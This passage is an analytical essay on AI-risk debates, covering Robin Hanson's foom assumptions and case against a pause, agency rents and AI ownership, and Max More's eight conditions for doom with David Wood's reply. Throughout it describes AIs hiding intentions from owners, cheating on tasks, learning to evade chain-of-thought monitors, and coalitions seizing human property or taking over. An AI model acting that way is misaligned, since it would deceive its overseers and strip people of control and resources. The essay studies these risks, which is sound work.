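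- An AI finds a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method.
- The method works for a very wide range of tasks, and goes on working until the AI is many orders of magnitude more capable.
- Nobody else gets hold of the method while the AI grows from insignificance to more power than the rest of the world combined.
- The AI manages the enormous coordination problems inside itself.
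- It acts as an agent, with plans and goals of its own, and is no longer a tool that other people control.
- Its goals, which used to suit its owners, change radically as it grows, so that it has no use for living humans.
- The owners test and monitor this very profitable system, yet they fail to notice the change or fail to stop it. Either everything happens too fast, or the AI hides its intentions.

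Hanson's estimate of "much less than one percent" is for all of these assumptions holding together. He reasons that very large advances are rare, as are advances that improve abilities across the board and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long, so something that is all three should be rarer still. He did not publish a probability for each assumption, so readers cannot check the multiplication.

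The assumption about agents has become much easier to accept since 2023. Hanson told Hanania that nearly all useful computer systems were specialised tools, and in March he had called the new chatbots especially unlike the systems that people feared. He had some expert support. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) discusses Eric Drexler's proposal, in which firms supply advanced AI as many narrow services, none of them broad enough to take over the world. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a unified agent would beat such a collection at most tasks once somebody could build one. Competing companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Hanson would expect the competition, but few people would still argue that useful AI will consist mostly of passive tools.

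### Why he would rather wait

Hanson accepts in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Hanson, 2017) that foom would justify a great deal of early work if it were likely and might come soon. Law, competition and politics could not restrain a system stronger than everyone else put together, so its makers would have to get the design right before it took off. If foom is unlikely, the people who build AI systems still have to control them, but the rest of society can mostly deal with problems as they appear.

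Hanson's main reason for waiting is that how to control something depends on its details. He wrote in *Foom update* (2022) that nobody in the year 1000 could have done much useful thinking about how to control cars or international courts. Another reason is that money invested now will pay for more research later, when researchers know what they are dealing with. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he also worried that if the public hears too many warnings too early, it may ignore a later one that matters. He doesn't mind a few people studying unlikely disasters, but he objects to foom taking up so much of the attention of those who think seriously about the future.

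In the same interview, Hanson used a small calculation to show why so much depends on lumpiness. He assumed that powerful AI is on average two centuries away. If it will arrive in one unpredictable jump, the chance is about one in 200 every year, including next year, and Hanson agreed that this is high enough to do something about. If it will arrive through many small advances that accumulate slowly, and researchers are nowhere near the end, the chance for next year is close to zero.

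He also fears that a pause would not be temporary. Some people worried about AI argue that even a tiny risk of extinction justifies a long delay, because humanity would get the same progress a little later. Hanson thinks progress is more fragile than they assume. In his view, rules inspired by nightmares about nuclear power have blocked most of its potential for seventy years.

This last point matters more to the case against a pause than his low probability does. If foom has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, and early research has a one-in-ten chance of finding the fatal flaw in time, then by the test from the discussion of More's principle, a delay is worthwhile if it sacrifices less than 0.01% of everything at stake. When the stake is the survival of humanity and all its descendants, that could still be a very large loss. So someone can accept Hanson's probability and still favour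 a pause. To reject one, Hanson also needs his claims that early research would find little and that restrictions might stop progress for good.

### Three transitions and seven assumptions

Critics of "AI Risk, Again" complained that three transitions are far too few to predict a fourth. Much in Hanson's own work supports them. When he fitted his preferred model only to data from before 1900, it implied that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold. One way of extending the pattern put the next growth mode in 1976 or 1996, dates that had already passed when he revised the paper. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote only that the evidence "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. When Yudkowsky asked him in 2008 how surprised he would be if the pattern failed, Hanson put the chance of failure between a quarter and a half.

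David Roodman, in a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, read the same history differently. He described growth that has sped up as the economy has become larger, without separate modes. The data may never settle the matter. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a researcher who had built an elaborate statistical model admitted that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may not beat a verbal argument.

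Hanson answered some of his critics on LessWrong. He wrote that they called his use of historical trends arbitrary but offered no other basis for estimating the rates and merely appealed to uncertainty. This is a reasonable defence of using history at all, but it doesn't justify his expectation that testers will have a decade to catch any problems. In 2008 he had expected the transition to take "a few years at most". In his paper's worked example, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He also thinks an even faster mode might follow within a year or two of the next one. His broader observation that single ventures hardly ever outgrow the world still stands, because it rests on the whole history of innovation and not on three cases.

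Another problem with counting assumptions is that they are not independent. An AI that had found a much faster way to improve itself would probably improve at many tasks. It would also need to keep its secret only briefly, so its owners would have little time to notice anything. In an invented example where each of the seven assumptions has a probability of one in three and they are unrelated, the chance of all seven is about one in 2,200. If the first has a probability of one in three, and each of the others has a probability of two in three once the earlier ones hold, the chance is about 3 per cent, or 64 times higher.

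But even if the assumptions are correlated, their joint probability can't exceed that of the least likely one. If the chance of an enormously faster method of self-improvement is one in a thousand, foom can't be likelier than that, even if everything else follows. Most of the disagreement is therefore about lumpiness, much as it was in 2008.

### Goals, monitoring and warning time

One of the seven assumptions, that an AI's goals change as it grows, is unnecessary. In *Linkpost What Are Reasonable AI Fears by Robin Hanson 2023*, a LessWrong discussion of the Quillette essay, a commenter pointed out that the goals may instead be wrong from the start, in a way that does no harm while the system is weak. Another replied that GPT-4 seemed to behave roughly as its makers intended and was unlikely to be faking. Both could be right, because a weak system whose goals were wrong in this way would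 also behave well. The first commenter's objection succeeds, and it means that more depends on testing.

Hanson is confident about testing because companies have money at stake. In his exchange with the LessWrong critics, he accused them of using the AI's superintelligence to explain why nobody noticed its early growth, when it would become superintelligent only after that growth. This is a good objection to any story in which the AI is brilliant from the beginning. But owners can miss things without being outwitted. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protected much of the internet's traffic, went undiscovered for about two years. Companies do watch their revenue closely, as Hanson replied, but an AI waiting for a better moment to misbehave would keep pleasing customers until then.

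Hanson's figure also leaves out the slower loss of control that several people who discussed the essay feared. One imagined a cyberwar in which governments release AI agents that are not superintelligent but follow orders too literally and wreck enemy power stations, dams and transport, killing millions. Hanson told Hanania that artificial life will eventually take over the Earth, and that its values will probably be unlike ours. On the slower dangers, he argues separately that law and competition can keep many AIs in check, as they now do people and firms.

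Waiting for a concrete problem may mean waiting too long if, as Yudkowsky argues, the first serious failure is also the last. Hanson expects clear signs of trouble early enough to act because he expects gradual progress, so his reply doesn't help anyone who doubts that progress will be gradual.

His rule also justifies waiting only for a limited time. He told AI Impacts that people should build up a field of research shortly before they need it, and in 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. In 2023 he still thought it was too early to learn much about controlling future systems, and wanted to work harder on control once the problems were concrete. Companies have since deployed AI agents on a large scale, and researchers can study how those agents fail. Even people who think foom is as unlikely as Hanson thinks it is now have much less reason to wait.

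## Hanson's case that humans and AIs can live under shared law, April 2023

Hanson's April 2023 essay in Quillette is mostly about a world without foom, in which many AIs gradually become more capable than people. He thinks humans can do well in that world without controlling what the AIs value, as long as people own enough of the economy and the AIs respect their property. He expects ordinary law and competition to bring about most of this, so he sees no need for a moratorium.

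Hanson had made this case long before the essay, in *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009). He wrote that when he asked his students what sort of robots they would like, most wanted them stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. He compared this to choosing a country to live in because its people are sickly. A sensible emigrant, he thought, looks for good trading partners and little crime, and hardly cares what the locals value. Once robots were vastly more capable than people, humans would be more like retirees choosing a country. With no skills to sell, they would mainly want neighbours who left their savings alone. He expected this to work if the robots kept the peace with humans by the same law they used among themselves.

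### Competition among many AIs

Hanson expects many organisations to supply many AIs, with several similarly able competitors in each line of work. Customers choose the ones that serve them best, and courts make suppliers pay for damage. When an AI misbehaves, its maker and its users suffer most of the harm, so both have reason to test it in unusual situations. The worst failures would resemble a military coup or a manager stealing from a firm's owners, which usually don't harm the rest of the world. Hanson would extend liability law to cover cases where outsiders might suffer more than the organisation responsible.

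Hanson treats propaganda the same way. He argues that teams of advertisers and video-game designers have been able to outwit individuals for decades, and that people cope by listening to rival persuaders and trusting other teams to advise them. AIs would work both for those trying to persuade people and for those advising them.

All of this depends on each venture being a small part of the world, and AI may change that. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AI can most easily replace the jobs people could do from home during the pandemic by taking in and sending out digital information. Many of these jobs are in company and government administration. If administration becomes cheap, Myerson expects larger organisations with fewer people directing them.

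Even with many firms, a single failure may affect much of the economy if they all use the same few models. Suppose a thousand ventures of equal size each have a 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of their AI. If the failures are independent, about ten ventures fail in a typical year, with little effect on the economy. If instead three models each run a third of the ventures, and all copies of a model fail together, the average loss is the same, but there is about a 3 per cent chance each year of losing at least a third of the economy at once.

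### Agency rents

In economics, an agent is someone who acts on another person's behalf, and agency rents are what the agent takes for itself because that person cannot fully observe it. An owner who could see everything would write a contract that punished any slacking, and the agent would get only enough to make the job worth doing.

Hanson uses these rents as a rough measure of how badly people control their organisations. Leaders of companies, charities and governments all collect them, and people who are culturally distant from the leaders, such as the poor, usually pay more. Hanson allows that rents may rise because AI managers may be faster, more competent and more distant from their human owners than any human manager is. But he wrote in *AI Risk, Again* that even an increase by "a factor of two or four" seems tolerable, because people would still have a rich and growing future.

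An invented example shows why. Suppose that people's businesses earn 100 a year and managers keep 5, leaving the owners 95. AI then takes over management and rents rise to 20 per cent. Without growth, the owners would get 80. But if the economy doubles every three months, as Hanson thinks it might, a year later the same businesses earn 1,600. The AIs take 320 and the owners get 1,280, more than thirteen times their original income. Rents would have to reach 94 per cent to leave the owners no better off than at the start.

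Hanson gives no figure for today's rents, but the argument works only if they are fairly low. If managers already took a quarter of everything, a fourfold rise would leave the owners nothing.

He had explained why he expects rents to stay moderate in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019), a reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano feared that machine learning would make it much easier to pursue what people can measure, such as profits or the number of complaints to the police, than what they really want. Some systems would come to seek influence for its own sake, and eventually so many might fail together that society could not recover. Hanson took this to mean that rents would grow until AI left people worse off than if they had never used it. He knew of nothing in the large economic literature on agents to support that. Most of its models assume perfectly rational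 agents, and the rents in them are usually modest. He asked readers to imagine a rich or royal twelve-year-old choosing people to manage a fortune or a kingdom, and doubted that more capable managers would leave the child worse off.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What Can the Principal Agent Literature Tell Us About AI*, looked for models in which the agent is smarter than the employer. They searched extensively and asked several specialists, but found only two. The great majority of models also assume that the employer knows every action the agent could take, which excludes the kind of accident that Yudkowsky fears. Hanson replied that ordinary working relationships are full of actions the employer never thought of, so if the models missed something important, economists would have had good reason to add it. He also said that anyone who thinks AI is a special case has to argue for it.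 But economists have had little reason to study employers who are much less intelligent than their employees, so the gaps in their models are weak evidence either way.

The size of future rents is also uncertain. Carlier and Davidson note that rents would rise if monitoring became harder and tasks more complex, but competition among AIs that anyone can copy would push them down.

They also asked Christiano what he had meant. He expected AIs to collect ordinary rents, not unusually high ones, save them, and later use their wealth to shape the future or even to fight. An agent who spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer has done terrible harm, but economists would not count that harm as an agency rent.

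The history of child monarchs includes both outcomes. Louis XIV became king of France at four, and Cardinal Mazarin, who governed for him, took an enormous fortune but left him a strong kingdom. Edward V of England inherited the throne at twelve, in 1483. His uncle Richard, the official Protector, took the crown within three months, and the boy disappeared. Hanson's measure fits Mazarin well, but Richard gained by removing the person he was supposed to serve.

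### Why freeing AIs would cost little

Hanson considers two kinds of AI revolution. In the mild one, the AIs take ownership of themselves and leave most other property alone. He thinks this would cost people very little, because AIs will earn barely more than they cost to run.

If running one copy of an AI costs $1 an hour and its work sells for $3, anyone with access to the AI can make money by running another copy, and the extra copies drive the price down. Once the price falls to $1.05, an owner makes only five cents an hour from a copy and would lose only that by setting it free. Hanson adds that free AIs might be better motivated, and that enslaved ones might revolt and cause great destruction. He therefore advises against enslaving any AI that could plausibly resent it.

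The calculation works for AIs that many people can copy, though less well for a company whose best model is secret and sells for far more than it costs to run. Hanson assumes that owners would keep their other assets, including patents, but an AI that owned itself might leave and take what made the company valuable.

Low wages for AIs also mean low wages for any human doing the same work. A person cannot live on $1.05 an hour, so people in Hanson's future need income from property.

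### Who ends up owning the economy

Hanson divides the world into AIs, people who own AIs or the things AIs need (such as hardware, energy, patents and land), and everyone else. Almost everyone alive today is in the third group. If all three groups save at similar rates and lose similar amounts to theft, the first two will grow richer relative to the third as AI becomes more valuable.

Hanson also thinks it plausible that the AIs will narrow the wealth gap with the owners if AIs are more patient or more productive than humans, or better protected from theft. He expects agency rents to add to the AIs' wealth. According to Carlier and Davidson, Hanson and Christiano agree that an AI gets rich through rents, because otherwise most of what it produces goes to its owner.

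Even tolerable rents add up quickly in a fast-growing economy. Suppose people start with all the world's capital, worth 100, and capital doubles every three months. Suppose also that AI managers keep 20 per cent of the returns on human property, and that both groups reinvest everything.

| Time | Total capital | Owned by people | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 year | 1,600 | 1,050 | 66% |
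| 2 years | 25,600 | 11,020 | 43% |
| 5 years | 105 million | 12.7 million | 12% |

After two years people are 110 times richer than at the start but own less than half of everything. At 5 per cent, the same decline in their share would take almost seven years. In reality people would have to spend some of their income, which would speed up the decline.

Hanson and Christiano can therefore agree about rents and still disagree about whether the outcome is acceptable. Hanson grants that humans might no longer be central to running civilisation. He notes that many critics reject this even if the AIs earned their position fairly, though it troubles him much less. But some of what people value, such as a say in what happens to the Earth, depends on their share of wealth rather than the total amount they have.

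### Insurance against mass unemployment

For people who own little, the most urgent danger is that AI suddenly takes most jobs. Hanson thinks this is likely enough to plan for, and that most humans might starve without enough charity. Some people want governments to tax local AI companies and pay everyone a basic income. Hanson would rather have people buy insurance backed by assets from around the world, because the new wealth may be concentrated in a few places.

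He sets out the scheme in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*. The organisers first define the event, perhaps as a fall in labour-force participation from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent in less than ten years, before a certain date. They buy a broad mix of shares, bonds and property, and split each unit of this mix into two claims. The first pays out the unit if the event happens, and the second if it doesn't. Workers buy the first claim and investors the second. If a unit costs $100 and the first claim costs $4, the second should cost $96. The organisers take no risk because one claim always pays.

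Hanson says everyone could also read the prices as a warning of how likely mass unemployment was. But investors would pay extra for a claim if they expected the assets to soar in value once machines did most of the work, so a $4 price would not mean exactly a 4 per cent chance.

By his reckoning, a worker earning $30,000 who faces a 1 per cent annual risk would pay about $300 a year, but that premium covers only one year's wages. To replace the wage permanently from assets that return 4 per cent, the worker would need $750,000, and a fair premium would be $7,500 a year. Much faster growth would reduce the payout needed, to $30,000 if assets returned 100 per cent a year. Whether the insurance pays also depends on how the event is defined. If participation fell from 62 per cent to 12 per cent, most workers would have lost their jobs and the insurance would pay nothing, although they might have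 sold their claims at a good price as participation fell.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that mass unemployment could damage society in ways that would hurt even the insured. Hanson answered that the damage would be smaller if more people had insurance. He admitted that regulations might forbid selling such claims to workers, and that he had never persuaded anyone worried about AI to pursue the idea.

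### Why coalitions rarely seize property

In the worse kind of revolution, which Hanson calls "grabby", a coalition of AIs and their human allies takes everyone else's property, and most humans are killed or starve. He accepts that this could happen but says it could happen without AI too: working adults, for example, could kill all the retirees today and take their savings.

Hanson's main answer to the worry that AIs may lack kindness and morality is that economists think morality does much less to prevent such seizures than many people believe. People obey the law chiefly because they fear punishment and disapproval. They also fear that a first seizure would make it easier to target them next. Hanson also expects AIs to think and act roughly like humans, because their makers will want them to fit into jobs designed for humans.

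A purely selfish coalition would weigh what it could take against the punishment it risks, the trade it would lose, and the danger of being robbed next. Retirees are safer than they look, because police officers and soldiers have parents and nearly every worker expects to grow old. But if AIs do all the work, humans have little left to trade, and if AIs also staff the police and the courts, any punishment depends on them. The remaining deterrent is the fear of being next, but an AI will never turn into a human, and a coalition that robbed only humans would have an obvious place to stop.

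Under Hanson's condition from 2009, AIs rely on one body of law for all property. Breaking that law to rob humans might then weaken every AI's claim to its own wealth, so AIs would protect human savings for selfish reasons. The argument is plausible when the law doesn't distinguish between owners, but people have often made that distinction.

### Property without bargaining power

The Cherokee held their land in the American South under treaties with the United States, and in 1832 they won a Supreme Court case against Georgia. The army forced them out anyway in 1838, and thousands died. The settlers who took over their farms kept respecting one another's property. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, thinks the cultural devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism is the closest precedent for what AI could do without appropriate measures. He recommends competition policy and changes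 to political institutions.

On the other side, children, pensioners and passive shareholders own much property that they could never defend by force. Their ownership is safe partly because people with power identify with them or expect to be in their place. It also depends on political institutions, which AI may weaken. Myerson suggests that the growth of a large, literate middle class in the twentieth century helped democracy spread, and that AI could reverse that growth by taking middle-class jobs. He also warns that the people who gain from a new technology may never compensate those who lose. Voters without jobs could still demand legal protection but could no longer strike.

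In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson answered the philosopher David Chalmers, whose ideal was a proof that AI systems, and any systems they build, will always have benign values. Hanson thought it easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under contract, to preserve particular loyalties. A commenter objected that property is only a social convention. Such a contract needs someone to enforce it, so it cannot protect people if the AIs stop accepting that convention.

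A reply to his 2009 post, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, gives a different reason to care about values. If you and a stranger both mainly want things for yourselves, the stranger's tastes hardly matter to you. But an AI that wanted you to be happy would be far better than one that only traded with you. The difference is greatest for people who have nothing to trade.

### What owners can observe

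Hanson accepts that AIs may deceive people when they can get away with it, but says the same is true of humans, which is why employers test for deception and watch more closely when conditions change.

Early experiments gave some support to the worry that language models would not simply do as their employers wished. Phelps and Ranson (2023) found in *Of Models and Tin-Men* that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their employer's objectives in a simple online shopping task, and the researchers could easily see this happening. A reader commenting on *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* brought the paper to Hanson's attention.

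Baker and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks by reading its written reasoning. When they trained the stronger model not to write about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and still cheated at a significant rate. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

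In Hanson's terms, poorer monitoring means higher rents, and owners can afford quite high rents if growth is fast enough. But his own list of what makes agents hard to manage includes easy coordination as well as hidden actions, and thousands of copies of one model may coordinate better than any group of human employees.

Bad monitoring can also damage the market as a whole. In a model by Ely and Szentes (2023), which appears in *An Economy of AI Agents*, machines can produce either goods for people or more machines, and some mutant machines multiply faster than they should. If buyers cannot reliably tell the mutants from sound machines, prices no longer direct resources to where people need them. Competition then fails to discipline the machines, even though nobody has broken a law or started a revolution.

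Owners who cannot control their AIs might stop using them. Carlier and Davidson expect this when people discover that they cannot enforce contracts with AIs, though one of their readers doubted that people would realise it promptly. A company may also keep using such AIs because its rivals do. Carlier and Davidson note that under strong competition, and especially in wartime, an owner can benefit from accepting a risk of catastrophe that leaves humanity worse off. The owners in Hanson's argument have good reason to prevent their own losses, but much less reason to prevent losses that fall mostly on others.

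### Hanson's later view

Hanson still wants AIs to be free, but in a later post, *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he gives a more ambitious reason. He argues that the world's dominant culture is drifting into habits that make it less able to survive, and he expects falling populations to bring a long pause in innovation. He thinks the most likely remedy is a competitive economy of digital minds, either brain emulations or human-level AIs, which would multiply quickly while competition weeded out the cultures that worked badly. He says their cultures would "quickly dominate the world", and he finds it inexplicable that some people expect the digital minds to exterminate humanity soon afterwards.

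When a reader asked why dominant minds would spare anyone holding useful resources, Hanson replied that industrial societies have not exterminated traditional farmers, and that farmers did not exterminate all foragers. Another reader answered that, until very recently, farmers exterminated foragers wherever they could reach them, and that the survivors lived mostly on land that was remote or of little use to farmers.

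The later argument also weakens one of Hanson's reassurances from 2023, that AIs would behave roughly like humans because they would have to fit into human jobs. In an economy dominated by digital minds, most of them would work for and with one another, and competition would favour whatever behaviour succeeded there. Hanson can accept this because he has always thought that law matters more than values. But the law would have to protect people from minds under little pressure to resemble them.

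## More's list of conditions for AI doom, June 2023

Hanson got his figure of "much less than one percent" from a list of assumptions about foom. In June 2023, Max More used a similar list against AI doom in his essay "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". He borrowed eight conditions and argued that all of them must hold before an AI could destroy humanity. David Wood of London Futurists replied that catastrophe has many possible routes, so their probabilities add up instead of shrinking, and More partly agreed.

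### More's first answer to the pause letter

More had already attacked the pause letter that spring in "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress". The Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon summarised the essay on 6 April. *AI Apocalypse* (Cannon, 2023) quotes More as calling the six-month moratorium "a terrible idea" and tougher measures "even worse", especially bombing data centres and jailing people for working on AI.

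More thought that China and Russia would probably not comply with a pause and might use it to get ahead. He preferred to let companies keep some of their research confidential, so that bad actors could not catch up quickly. He also expected a pause to hold back medical research, and he warned of a "hardware overhang", in which chips keep improving and accumulating during the pause, so labs can suddenly train much larger systems when it ends. Continuous progress in small steps might be safer.

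The overhang is a minor problem for a six-month pause. If labs would otherwise have quadrupled the computing power of their largest training runs every year, a six-month pause would leave them one doubling behind. After six years they would be behind by a factor of about 4,000, though companies would be unlikely to keep buying chips they could not use. Yudkowsky's plan addressed the overhang by shutting down the large clusters and tracking the chips.

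More did want some caution. According to Cannon, he opposed connecting powerful AI to dangerous systems, preferred special-purpose AI to general AI, and asked for reasonable transparency. He also doubted that a superintelligence would harm people, because it could gain more by trading with them, an argument based on the economic principle of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals, while a person can write one report or cook ten meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up one report for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a tenth of a report. If the person trades meals to the AI for half a report each, both gain.

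But if the AI took over the person's kitchen and ran another copy of itself there, it would get 100 meals an hour instead of ten. Comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people whose resources it cannot take, but no reason to leave them those resources if it can take them. More also argued that there would probably be many AIs with conflicting goals, so no single one would rule. He used this argument again in June as one of the eight conditions.

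### The eight conditions

More took the conditions from Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon. Freethink's profile, *Rohit Krishnan*, describes him as an engineer and economist who used to run a hedge fund. His *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, written when ChatGPT was new, sets out a formula for "Scary AI" modelled on the Drake equation. The astronomer Frank Drake devised that equation in 1961 while preparing the agenda for a meeting about detecting extraterrestrial life. It multiplies factors such as how fast stars form and what share of them have planets to give the number of detectable civilisations. Krishnan's formula likewise multiplies the probabilities of the things he thinks a disastrous AI would need.

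| Condition | Krishnan's reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Real intelligence | The AI has to think through problems, which takes more than matching patterns. |
| Agency | It needs goals of its own and has to act on them unprompted. |
| Ability to act in the world | A clever AI with a false picture of the world would fail. |
| Uncontrollability | People cannot predict or correct what it does. |
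| Uniqueness | Competing AIs would keep one another in check. |
| Alien morality | An AI with roughly human morality would leave people safe. |
| Self-improvement | A villain who cannot become much more capable can do only limited damage. |
| Deception | If people could see its intentions, they would switch it off. |

Krishnan's formula has a ninth factor, fast development, because people with enough time could test and correct even a deceptive AI. More's list, as Wood quotes it, leaves this out. Using his own numbers, Krishnan got a lower risk than most other estimates, but he wrote that listing the factors had made him "vastly more sympathetic" to people who worry about AI.

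### Multiplying the conditions

If the eight conditions are independent and each has a 50 per cent chance, the chance that all of them hold is about 0.4 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about 17 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 43 per cent. The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure. Raising the estimate for each condition from 56 to 92 per cent raises the chance of disaster from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent.

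People who worry about AI use this method too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report Krishnan cites, multiplied six probabilities and reached about 5 per cent for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He later raised the figure above 10 per cent. Carlsmith estimated each probability assuming that the earlier conditions held, whereas Krishnan treated his factors as independent.

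Krishnan defends that assumption by pointing out that an AI can improve itself without being fast, or deceive people without being uncontrollable. This shows only that the conditions are distinct. Like Hanson's assumptions about foom, they are probably correlated, since a much more intelligent AI would also tend to be harder to control and better at deceiving people and improving itself.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, AI becomes extremely capable and each condition has a 90 per cent chance. In the other, progress stalls and each has a 10 per cent chance. Each condition is still 50 per cent likely overall, but if the conditions are independent within each future, the chance that all eight hold is about 22 per cent, 55 times the original figure.

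Krishnan acknowledged the problem, writing that "at the extremes all correlations go to 1", a lesson he took from finance. He excluded AIs so intelligent that people would be like dust to them. Yudkowsky fears something close to such an AI, so the exclusion removes much of what the two sides disagree about.

His better defence is that he expects people to adjust each factor with the others in mind, for instance by asking whether an AI as intelligent as a human is more likely to be uncontrollable. Multiplying is correct if they estimate each condition's probability assuming that all the earlier ones hold, but people often forget to do this. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, by giving him a 50 per cent chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump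 won, and although events with a 2 per cent chance do happen, a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was also more likely to survive the later ones.

Some correlations might lower the risk. Krishnan thinks an AI that people have trained, and that has learned to act in their world, would pick up much of their morality. If so, an AI that can act would be less likely to have an alien morality. However, an AI could learn what people value without valuing it itself.

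### Conditions that doom may not need

A condition belongs in the multiplication only if disaster is impossible without it, and several of the eight fail this test. Uniqueness is the most doubtful, because many AIs could push humans aside together or destroy them while fighting each other. Krishnan mentions the argument that AIs might coordinate better with each other than with people, but he regards it as mostly speculative fiction. He relies instead on history, in which competition has been the best protection against powerful agents.

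Doom does not require self-improvement if human engineers improve the AI until it is dangerous. Deception is unnecessary if people see what the AI intends but cannot stop it, or if its owners make too much money from it to switch it off. Even alien morality may not be needed, since a human dictator with an obedient AI could do terrible damage.

Yudkowsky's institute bases its case for doom on a shorter list. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that building such an AI would be lethally dangerous. Uniqueness, self-improvement and deception are not among these four claims. If each claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is 6 per cent. At 80 per cent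 each, it is 41 per cent.

A shorter list is not necessarily fairer, because listing conditions separately might expose a weak step. The claim about lethal danger, for example, includes the AI's ability to act, to escape control and to overcome any resistance. But splitting a condition should not change the overall probability. If someone gives a condition a 50 per cent chance and then divides it into two equally likely, independent parts, each part has to get about 71 per cent. Someone who gives every item 50 per cent regardless can make the estimated risk as small as they like by dividing the conditions further.

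The estimated chance of disaster also changes as conditions are met. Krishnan described ChatGPT as entirely reactive, which today's AI agents are not, though users usually set the agents' goals. If real intelligence, agency and the ability to act become certain and the other five conditions stay at 50 per cent, the estimate rises from 0.4 per cent to about 3 per cent.

### Wood's many routes

In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) replied to More on 23 June, objecting that he had considered only one way for things to go wrong. An advanced AI might have design flaws or the wrong settings, get hacked, face a situation its makers had not foreseen, or interact with other AIs in unexpected ways. Wood groups such failures into four families and argues that their probabilities add up.

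If four independent routes to catastrophe each have a 5 per cent chance, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.95 to the fourth power, or 81.5 per cent. That leaves an 18.5 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. Adding the four chances gives 20 per cent, which is slightly too high because it counts a future with two catastrophes twice.

In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), Wood warns that the few people who control systems close to human-level general intelligence could themselves cause a catastrophe. More's eight conditions do not cover this danger, because an AI that obeyed these people would be controllable and might not have an alien morality.

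Correlation lowers Wood's total but usually raises More's. If the four routes have a common cause, such as careless companies, and always occur together, the chance of catastrophe is only 5 per cent. The routes may also overlap. An AI's failure in an unfamiliar situation because of a design flaw is one disaster that fits two of the descriptions.

Adding up the ways a disaster could happen can exaggerate the risk, just as multiplying the conditions it requires can understate it. Someone who gives twenty independent routes a 5 per cent chance each arrives at a combined risk of 64 per cent. It is easy to think of another way for a new technology to fail, but hard to justify giving it 5 per cent rather than 0.05 per cent.

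Wood writes that humanity's end would result from a combination of adverse developments in two or more of the factors he lists, so his own account is not purely additive either. If four independent factors each have a 5 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least two do is 1.4 per cent. With ten independent factors at 20 per cent each, it is 62 per cent. A reader would need the number of factors and some estimate of the probability of each to tell whether his argument implies a small or a large risk.

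A complete estimate requires both multiplication and addition. The probability of any one route is the product of the probabilities of its necessary steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. Any one route is enough for a catastrophe, so the total is the sum of the routes' probabilities, corrected for overlap. If the story with eight conditions has a 0.4 per cent chance and is separate from Wood's four routes, including it raises the total from 18.5 to 18.9 per cent. More could therefore be right about that story without having shown much about the overall danger.

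The "Swiss cheese" argument for layered safeguards, which Mindplex reports from the veterans' debate of January 2026, also relies on multiplying probabilities, because a failure has to get through a hole in every layer. The argument is good as long as the layers do not tend to fail together.

### More's answer of 26 June

More answered three days later in a comment beneath Wood's post. He admitted that he "was uneasy about the multiplicative approach". In his essay he had explained it, but then listed his own obstacles to an AI disaster without multiplying them. He still thought this approach mostly right for the specific doom that "some voices are loudly proclaiming". For the full range of AI risks, he agreed that his list did not apply and that Wood's additive approach "makes a lot of sense". He concluded that he and Wood might not disagree much, since they were discussing different sets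 of risks, and promised to make this clearer on his blog.

A list of obstacles is easier to defend than a list of necessary conditions, because an obstacle such as rivalry among AIs can make a takeover harder without making it impossible. But without probabilities, a list of obstacles cannot show that the risk is tiny. It gives people reasons to lower their estimates but does not establish by how much, and they need to know that to weigh the benefits of a pause against its drawbacks.

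More's restriction of his argument to doom is effective against Yudkowsky, who has a fairly specific scenario in mind. It is less effective against the extinction statement, whose signatories did not say how AI might cause extinction. Several of Wood's routes could also end in doom. For example, an AI with the wrong settings might kill everyone without having secretly improved itself.

More rejected outright another of Wood's criticisms, that he had offered only two choices, stopping AI or hurrying to get its benefits. Wood had compared humanity to travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river and can take time to find a safer crossing. More replied that he had never called for speed without safeguards. His essay ended with measures that would slow AI development compared with doing nothing, and he wanted to hold AI companies liable for harm.

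They still disagreed about regulation. Wood would let people learn from mistakes that cause local harm, but wanted stricter rules where a failure could ruin the whole world. More saw no conflict between his proposals and the research Wood suggested, which included studying where past regulation had succeeded or failed. He mainly wanted to avoid a central government department for AI.

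## Liability instead of a pause, from 2023

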